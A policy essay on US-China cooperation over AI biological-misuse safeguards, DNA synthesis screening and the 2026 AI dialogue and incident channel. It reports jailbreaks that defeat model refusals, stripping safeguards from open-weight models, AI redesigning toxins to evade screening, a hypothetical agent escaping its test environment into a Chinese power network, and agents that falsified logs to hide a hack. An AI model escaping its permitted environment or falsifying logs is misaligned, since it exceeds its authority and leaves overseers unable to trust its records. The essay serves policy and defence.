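An engineered epidemic would cross borders as smallpox did, so neither the United States nor China could count on escaping an outbreak that began in the other. The people most likely to start one may also be outside either government's control. A state has to consider retaliation and the danger to its own population, but a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible may care about neither. Treasury Secretary Bessent has suggested that the two governments discuss keeping biological weapons capabilities from such groups, according to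 Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Economists would call the safeguards on AI models a weakest-link problem. If American and Chinese models are equally capable, a group that can use either will pick the one with weaker safeguards, so those safeguards determine how well people in both countries are protected. If the strength of the American safeguards is 8 and that of the Chinese safeguards is 2, raising the American figure to 9 achieves nothing, but raising the Chinese figure to 5 makes people in both countries safer. Even an American who wants China to lose every other contest therefore has a reason to help Chinese developers strengthen their safeguards. Each side also gains more from improving its own safeguards if the other does the same, as in an assurance game.

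American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the government's estimates from mid-2026. Strong safeguards on the best American models therefore keep their most dangerous abilities from terrorists for about that long, until a Chinese model catches up.

### How much AI helps a beginner

A chatbot might teach a beginner what experts already know, while specialised design tools might help an expert create proteins or genetic sequences that don't exist in nature. Most of the published evidence concerns chatbots, which do well on written tests. On a 2025 test of practical virology problems, OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 percent of questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own fields. But someone who gets good advice may still fail to carry it out in a laboratory.

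*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

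Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) without it. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people would have finished with it and five without it, and that difference would probably not have been statistically significant. Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added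 this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial suggests that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into capable virologists. It provides much less evidence about what a group could do if it included a trained biologist, had more than eight weeks or used a newer model. Making a virus is also only one part of making a weapon, so the trial can't be used to estimate the chance of an attack.

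OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their safeguards before the trial produced any results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous conversations. Its policy requires these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain biological or similar weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, though it had not established that it could. In a small trial Anthropic ran, plans written with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as plans written with the internet alone.

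That July, OpenAI classed ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, which under its policy means a model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI called the decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same classification. That month Anthropic kept its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.6, but concluded that the model had not reached the company's next threshold, which concerns help to a state's weapons programme.

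These decisions show only that the companies could not rule out that their models are dangerous. Each company also evaluates its own models, and it may want to look responsible or to release a product quickly. Safeguards make sense even without knowing how dangerous today's models are, because the possible harm is enormous and classifiers cost little by comparison. But a government would need better evidence to ask a rival to accept expensive restrictions.

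### Safeguards on models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use classifiers to block dangerous conversations, ban suspicious customers, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Once a company publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), people can run the model without the classifiers or bans. Anyone with some skill and a modest amount of compute can also train it to stop refusing.

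Published tests suggest that Chinese open-weight models have had weak safeguards to begin with. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The requests covered many kinds of harm, so these figures don't measure biological risk specifically. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek had done worse than any other model in his company's test of whether models would give out rare information relevant to biological weapons. But Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter chip controls, and it did not publish the test.

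The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese state-backed institute, tested Chinese and American models in 2025 and could not rule out that most needed extra precautions against biological and chemical risks. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* concludes that China has done worse than the United States at keeping models from giving dangerous biological answers. Nobody has published a laboratory trial that shows how much a Chinese model that does not refuse dangerous requests would help a beginner, so there is less evidence about the danger from missing safeguards than about their absence.

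American developers release open-weight models too. Before OpenAI published one in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and found it only slightly more capable than existing open models, including Chinese ones. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the model. That reasoning is fair for a single release, but if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

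### What Chinese documents say about biological misuse

American officials could cooperate more easily if Beijing already saw the problem. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones, all collected in April 2024. It found quite strong agreement that AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though Chinese authors raised the subject less often.

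The two countries approached the danger differently. The American documents focused on how much AI adds to what someone could already do with the internet. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested models for answers about hazardous chemicals, but classed the subject as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. Such a test can show that a model refuses to answer a forbidden question, but not whether it would help a user who asked a series of innocent-looking ones.

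In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a draft standard for AI services, then removed the reference from a later draft. In September 2025 the committee published version 2.0 of its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also advises developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. The framework is much closer to American thinking than the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

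The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, a voluntary code that Chinese and American scientists wrote together, set out ten principles for biological research. Under the guidelines, scientists should consider how others might misuse their work, including when they publish it, and institutions should train and supervise their staff. The guidelines don't cover AI models, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces much the same choice as a biologist deciding whether to publish a risky result.

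Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Andrew Yao agreed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The Bletchley Declaration, which both governments signed in 2023, warns of "potential intentional misuse" of advanced AI, in a passage quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). It also names biotechnology as an area of special concern, but it sets no limit on what AI systems may do.

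### Which safety knowledge rivals can share

An American who shows a Chinese colleague how to make a model safer may also reveal how to make it more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four ways in which cooperation could backfire. It could speed up AI development everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about something other than AI, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

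Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can most safely work together on verification methods and on protocols, meaning written procedures and standards. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Shared computing facilities and joint tests of models are harder, because the facilities have many uses and the tests may contain secrets. The researchers distinguish collaboration, in which the parties do the work together, from coordination, in which they agree on a goal and pursue it separately. Coordination would be enough for much of what the United States wants from China on biological risk, because each government could make its own companies test and protect their models without inspecting the other country's models.

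### Common tests

In November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. At a minimum, they could tell each other which dangers they test for and what result would make them delay releasing a model. They could then exchange methods and scores, and finally the test questions.

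China would probably learn more than the United States at first, since American companies and institutes have done more of this testing. But Americans would benefit if Chinese developers began to look for this danger, which they now mostly treat as a matter of forbidden content. Comparable results would also let each government judge claims about the other's models without relying on a competitor's word.

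The test questions are the most sensitive part. A good test of whether AI can help with a biological weapon has to cover the steps that experts consider most difficult, so a rival could learn from the questions what those experts know. A rival could also use the scores to guide the training of a model for weapons work. Testers' methods for getting the best performance out of a model are also sensitive, because developers can use them to improve ordinary products. Bucknall and colleagues note that asking models to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and that some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

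Siddiqui and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the two governments discuss tests of dangerous capabilities. Officials could do this and still heed the warnings of Bucknall and colleagues if they discuss which dangers to test for and where to set thresholds, but keep the test questions secret. The two sides could also share testing software without the questions. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes such software, Inspect, for anyone to use. They could also copy the design used by Hong and colleagues, which substitutes a harmless virus for a dangerous one, so that neither side has to discuss real weapons.

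### Warnings about misuse

A company may notice that someone is using its model to develop a pathogen, or discover a trick that gets past the safeguards of many models. Leading American developers agreed in 2025 to exchange this kind of information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with no Chinese members. If an American company bans a dangerous customer, nobody tells Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the customer can try their models next.

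A warning would help most where the attacker lives or plans to strike, and neither government can know in advance which country that will be. But the sender takes most of the risk. It may reveal an intelligence source or how it monitors users. If it describes a way around safeguards that still works, the recipient could use it against the sender's models before anyone has fixed them. American companies would also worry about giving Chinese police the names of users, because Beijing could label a dissident a biological threat.

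The two governments could limit these risks by deciding beforehand what a warning contains. A notice that a certain kind of attack exists, sent after developers have had time to repair their own models, would reveal far less than a log of conversations. The governments could share names only when an attack seemed close. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries start with a common definition of an AI incident, which they could agree on without sharing secrets.

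### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Turning a design into a living pathogen requires physical material, and laboratories often order DNA from specialist companies. Before making the DNA, companies that screen orders check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Screening offers some protection whichever AI model the customer used, even one with no safeguards.

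Most DNA companies that screen orders have done so voluntarily. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a provider can win customers by skipping the checks. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 providers, and 36 filled them. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI joined DNA companies in asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*.

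On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires DNA orders to be screened in part of the market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers new machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027, and scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

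U.S. policy on gene synthesis screening exempts private buyers. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, but Congress has not passed it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the current policy doesn't apply outside the United States or cover machines already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The agency that has to write the standards has no guaranteed funding for the work.

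China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, which recommends that the American and Chinese governments put screening DNA orders on the agenda of their AI talks. ChinaTalk describes the measure as narrow, fairly easy to verify and little burden for AI developers, since the DNA companies do most of the screening. The small burden on developers matters in Washington, where many officials will reject anything that might slow American AI.

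The United States could also spread screening without an agreement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, notes that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep American customers. This would work best on companies that sell a lot to the United States and poorly on those that serve only China. For security reasons, a December 2025 law keeps federal money from some Chinese biotechnology companies, and a company that can't win American orders does not have this reason to follow American rules.

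If the governments cooperated, they would exchange standards, lists of dangerous sequences and perhaps reports of refused orders. Both countries would gain, because a customer whom an American company turned away could no longer simply order from a Chinese one. But a list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker, and an order can reveal a drug company's plans. Scientists from the United States, China and Europe, including Yao, have built a system called SecureDNA that encrypts both the orders and the list, so that neither the provider nor the screening service learns the other's secrets. They tested it on orders from providers in all three places.

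Public information about screening can help attackers find providers that don't screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80 percent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, but they also want it to stay hard for attackers to identify the rest. American and Chinese inspectors would therefore have to tell each other privately about providers with weak screening.

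AI may also weaken the screening. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They helped the software's makers improve it, and it then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to remain toxic. They published the general result but left the sensitive data with an international biosecurity organisation that decides who may see it. Washington and Beijing could use a similar arrangement for test questions or lists of sequences that neither wants to give the other directly.

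### Minimum safeguards before release

The most ambitious of these proposals is a joint rule on what developers must do before publishing a capable model's weights. Each government would promise to enforce the rule on its own companies. The rule might require a developer to train away the model's refusals and then test how dangerous it is, as OpenAI did, and to withhold the weights if the danger exceeded an agreed level.

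Developers might also make open models safer by leaving dangerous knowledge out of them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of several fairly small models. The models performed normally on unrelated subjects and resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, even after training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about it. A serious weakness of the method is that such a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it during a conversation. The method may also work less well on the largest models, which can work out more of what they were never taught. China's own framework already recommends something similar, so American officials would not be asking Beijing to accept a foreign idea.

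Both countries would be safer under such a rule, but Chinese companies would give up more. Their open-weight models have won them users around the world, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Beijing could reasonably suspect Washington of using biology as an excuse to hold back Chinese competitors. The rule would be easier to defend against that suspicion if it applied only to models above a high level of biological danger and let companies publish filtered versions of those models.

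Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, this rule would be fairly easy to check. Once a Chinese company has published a model, American testers can download it and examine its safeguards without asking anyone's permission, and Chinese testers can do the same with an American model. They would find a violation too late for the model to be withdrawn, but the risk of exposure would discourage future violations. Closed models are harder to check, though each side can open an account and see what the model refuses.

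### Why sceptics would keep their distance

Many American sceptics object to sharing anything with a rival that is behind. In September 2026 Trump said of China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. A joint test might show Chinese engineers what American models can do, and a discussion of safeguards might show them where those safeguards fail. This is a strong objection to exchanging test questions or access to unreleased models, but a much weaker one to DNA screening, which reveals nothing about either country's AI.

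Suspicions about state weapons programmes are harder to overcome. Washington and Beijing already accuse each other's laboratories of dangerous research, so each could fear that the other's biologists were attending AI safety talks to learn which kinds of AI help would be useful to a weapons programme. Safeguards on commercial models would not restrain a state programme, since a government can train its own model or remove the safeguards from an open one. An agreement that officials presented as a solution to biological weapons in general would promise too much, as the Convention did.

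Some sceptics might also doubt that AI safeguards deserve so much diplomatic effort when the best trial found that AI helped beginners so little. Gronvall, who supports screening, calls it only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. These protect people from natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones, and the United States can pay for them whatever China does. But they take years to build and don't prevent an attack, so the United States should spend more on them while still seeking safeguards on Chinese models and DNA suppliers.

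The two governments can take these precautions against terrorists even if neither trusts what the other says about its own laboratories. In 2004 both voted for Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every country to keep biological weapons from non-state groups. Rules for AI developers and DNA suppliers would extend that duty to companies each government already regulates, and neither government would have to open its military laboratories to inspection.

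## Official talks between Washington and Beijing on AI

Each government can tighten its own safeguards against biological misuse without consulting the other, but to exchange warnings and test methods, officials on each side have to know whom to call and what they may reveal. Washington and Beijing first agreed to hold official talks on AI in November 2023. Three years later they had also agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but they had told the public almost nothing about how either would work.

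### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit in California, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the first talks, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who was in charge of North American affairs at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese delegation.

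Afterwards, each government published its own account. The Americans said they had explained their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

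The delegations had come to discuss different things. American officials wanted to compare technical risks and regarded chip controls as a national security matter that was not open to negotiation. Beijing saw those controls as the part of American AI policy that hurt China most. The timing probably didn't help either, because the American election was six months away and Chinese officials had little reason to make concessions to a team that might soon be gone. Each government co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN General Assembly that year, but the resolutions set out general principles and required neither country to do anything for the other.

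Biden and Xi achieved something more specific at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed, according to the White House, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government published nearly the same words, which it had not done after Geneva. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's was new.

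The statement covers the decision to fire but not the steps that lead up to it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision. The promise also required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let software start a nuclear war. Biden left office nine weeks later, before officials could turn the statement into rules about warning systems or targeting.

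### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Official talks on AI then seem to have lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the two presidents wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said they had also agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not say who would take part or when.

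Officials in both countries had grown more worried that spring, after Anthropic released its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. But by July the governments had still announced few details of the dialogue, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks. A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called it their "first dialogue" on AI under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, chaired it. In earlier talks, the two sides had discussed telling each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs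 csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

The trade talks gave the AI discussions two senior sponsors, Bessent and He Lifeng, who meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. The Geneva talks on AI had neither advantage. But the two men spend most of their time bargaining over tariffs, farm goods and minerals, and neither runs his country's cyber defences. A trade dispute could also interrupt the work on AI.

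Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Nobody has explained how the military line and the AI channel would work together. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese military network, officials might waste time deciding which to use.

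### Where the two accounts differ

The two governments did not agree on a name for the new body. The White House called it the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's Foreign Ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue. When reporters asked about the difference, the ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but did not promise to use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes this reply alongside a post in which Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new name.

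The accounts of the channel also differ slightly. The White House described it as a way to calm serious incidents, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The Chinese ministry, quoted in The Straits Times, referred only to "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Officials could ignore minor accidents under the American wording, but it is unclear whether they could under the Chinese wording. Neither government gave a starting date, listed which incidents would justify using the channel or said what information it would share.

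The date of the next meeting was a little uncertain. The White House said the dialogue would meet "by November" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said it would meet in November.

These differences are minor compared with those after Geneva, when each side described a separate grievance. In September 2026 both governments announced the same two things. The name could still cause trouble if the two sides have to define which systems the channel covers, because a Chinese engineer could reasonably take "super intelligence" to mean systems that don't yet exist.

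### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He said the United States wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple" from China, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which draws on the text the Treasury released. On AI, he wanted the two governments to guard against shared dangers and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

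Bessent also made the agenda more specific. The September announcements had mentioned only risks and benefits, and he added the exchange of testing methods and ways to keep people in charge of advanced models. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports his remark that the two countries were still establishing the incident channel. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

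Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. When Bessent described their military pledge to CNBC, he spoke both of "any military decisions that SI makes" and of "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The first phrase is much broader. It would cover a drone picking its own target, but a general might not call one drone strike a major action.

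Xinhua's account was vaguer and did not mention military decisions. It reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the pledge Bessent described does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

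The Lima statement is therefore firmer than the Shenzhen pledge, because both governments put it in writing in almost the same words, although it covers much less. The Shenzhen pledge would matter more if it were real, because armies are likely to use AI in thousands of ordinary decisions long before they use it in a nuclear launch. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. Even if a human must approve each strike, having only ten seconds to do so may leave them without real control over the decision.

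### The round planned for 27 November

The leaders' statements left the details to officials, who were due to meet again before the end of November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from a Taiwanese news site, gave the date as 27 November and said both sides had confirmed it. The teams had been working in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. As in September, the preparations were part of the trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next dialogue was set for that month.

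It is not clear whether the meeting took place. There is no known public report of it or of any agreement. The officials may have met privately, or postponed the session until after the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet in December.

The silence is still odd, because the same governments publicised a less sensitive meeting that week. Their working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, had told Ng that the two sides might start with farm trade because it is easier to advance than AI and chips.

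### What an incident channel would need

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow connected two governments that controlled their own missiles. With AI, a private company will usually be the first to know when something goes wrong, and it may prefer to keep quiet. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its main AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

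Existing laws require companies to report only some incidents involving AI agents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report certain safety incidents to a state office. The law's definition of an incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a developer might not have to report an agent that entered a foreign network and harmed nobody. Chinese rules require most network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours. Those rules were written for victims of break-ins, so a company whose own agent broke into someone else's network might not think they applied.

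The experts who spoke to VOA differed on what would trigger a notice. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expected governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer notices and spare companies some embarrassment. But a notice is most useful before any harm occurs, while the other government is still trying to work out who is in its network and why. A better test might be whether the other side could mistake the incident for an attack by the state. That test would cover entry into the network of a power company or ministry even if it caused no damage, but not entry into an online shoe shop's.

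Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can admit an accident without admitting that it intended harm, but it will rarely admit an attack. In practice, the channel would therefore mostly carry news of accidents, along with questions and denials about other incidents. Sisson adds that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, or equally critical infrastructure, both leaders should learn of it quickly.

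Neither government has said who would answer at each end of the line, a question raised by Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times. Triolo expects the line to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the institutions that already work on AI safety. In the United States that could mean CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests models. But CAISI's staff could not vouch for what American spies or soldiers were doing, so they would need a quick way to ask. China would have to choose among an internet regulator, several ministries and the Communist Party's own offices. Bessent and He can sponsor such a system, but they are too busy to run it around the clock.

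The two countries set up a similar channel in 2015, when President Barack Obama and Xi created a dialogue on cybercrime with its own hotline. Ministers met three times in little over a year. In 2017 Trump's first administration replaced it with another dialogue, which met once and then lapsed. The arrangement had depended on the attention of senior politicians, as the AI channel does now.

### An agent in the wrong network

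Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent is meant to attack only copies of websites on the company's own servers, but it reaches the open internet through a badly configured connection. By midnight it is inside a Guangdong power company's network, looking for passwords.

Suppose an AI system in an American data centre broke into a network in Guangdong without orders from anyone in Washington. Chinese engineers could see that the commands came from the United States and that the attacker worked faster than any person, but they could not see that Washington had not ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other, in a case like this, that it was not under deliberate attack. Beijing might cut connections, retaliate against an American network or assume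 the attack was deliberate.

With a working channel, the American company would discover the escape, stop the agent and call a duty officer in Washington. The officer would check that no American agency was responsible, then send Beijing a short notice listing when the agent got in, the internet addresses it used, the systems it reached and when the company shut it down. Chinese engineers could compare these details with their own records. If the agent's commands had stopped at the stated time, the engineers would have some reason to believe the rest of the notice.

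How much Beijing should believe a notice from Washington that an incident was an accident depends on when it expects Washington to send one. Suppose Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expects Washington to send a notice after 90 percent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 30 percent of attacks. A notice then lowers the probability of an attack from 50 percent to 25 percent, because 30 is a quarter of 30 plus 90. Silence raises it to almost 88 percent, because Washington would stay silent after 70 percent of attacks but only 10 percent of accidents.

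Once both sides rely on a channel, silence becomes evidence of hostility. If an American company's AI causes an accident and the company needs a week to understand it, Washington will have nothing to report in the meantime, and Beijing may take the accident for an attack. Such a delay is realistic. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 indicates that the company took about a week after the attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A duty officer should therefore send an early notice, say how uncertain it is, and correct it later. Unless companies are required to report incidents quickly, a channel could make some crises worse.

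Protecting secrets is hardest when the agent has found a new weakness in widely used software. The power company needs to know about the weakness to keep others out. But American power companies may use the same software, and since 2021 Chinese law has required makers of network products to report such weaknesses to the government within two days. As with warnings about biological misuse, American officials could hold back the details until a repair was ready, while telling Beijing at once how to block the agent. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful during tense periods, but he expects its survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

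If an agent were built on a Chinese open-weight model, the developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, would not know who had downloaded the model, and Beijing could not order a stranger in a third country to switch the agent off. The duty to report would therefore have to fall on whoever runs an agent as well as on the company that trained the model. Even then, the Chinese government could sometimes only deny responsibility, as a guilty government also would.

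### Chinese proposals for the agenda

Chinese leaders have mostly offered principles. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Xi said at the opening of the Washington summit that AI should always remain "under human control" and serve people's well-being. In 2025 his government also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and offered to host it in Shanghai. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI during his visit to Shenzhen, so Beijing is unlikely to get more from him than bilateral talks.

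Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, has made a more practical proposal that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks. The channel would need these terms. Wu also asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. If American officials report break-ins and Chinese officials report harmful content, each side will think the other is hiding something.

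China has experience with this sort of work, because it led the group in which the five recognised nuclear powers compiled a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms, published in 2015. But the idea has limits, since the glossary took about three years and a government can agree on what "deterrence" means without giving up any weapons. For AI, officials could start with the dozen or so words that a duty officer would need in the first hour of a crisis.

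Gilad Abiri, the Peking University lawyer who criticised American deregulation, argued in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This fits Bessent's wish to compare tests, and it deals with dangers earlier than an incident channel can. It is also more contentious in Washington, where any duty on Chinese developers would raise the question of whether American developers should have a matching one.

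### Whether Beijing wants relief from the chip controls

American sceptics object that Beijing joins these talks to get chips. They can cite the Geneva meeting on safety, which Chinese officials used to complain about American restrictions. Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks strengthens this suspicion, because the same officials discuss market access in the next session. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing as saying after the Shenzhen meeting that Washington must take "concrete steps" over the chip rule it had just issued.

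Beijing could benefit from talks on AI even without a formal concession, because American officials might hold back new technology restrictions to avoid spoiling the next meeting. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had frozen some technology restrictions to protect its trade talks with China.

The evidence that AI talks have kept Washington from tightening chip controls is weak so far, since Washington issued its rule on rented chips while officials were still preparing the next round. China evidently wants relief from the controls, but it has kept talking without getting it. It may also want to reduce the risk of runaway AI agents, since Chinese power companies and hospitals are as exposed to them as American ones are.

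Supporters of the dialogue answer that it gives the United States information. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco that talking is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI. Her experience is relevant because enforcing export controls depended on learning what Chinese buyers were doing. She also mentioned learning about Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which would give a Chinese official who read her remarks good reason to say less.

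Americans will learn more from the talks if China sends engineers rather than diplomats who read out prepared statements, which reveal little beyond the official line. An engineer who explains which tests a Chinese laboratory runs, or cannot answer a question about them, reveals a good deal about how seriously the laboratory takes a danger. The Chinese delegation will learn about American practice in the same way, so the American side should favor subjects on which it would be glad for China to copy American methods, such as how to detect that an AI agent has escaped.

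Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts the talks can go much further. He thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, and so has little reason to accept limits. McGuire still sees value in a dialogue that helps each government understand the risks. Chan thinks a "grand bargain" on AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to let officials talk.

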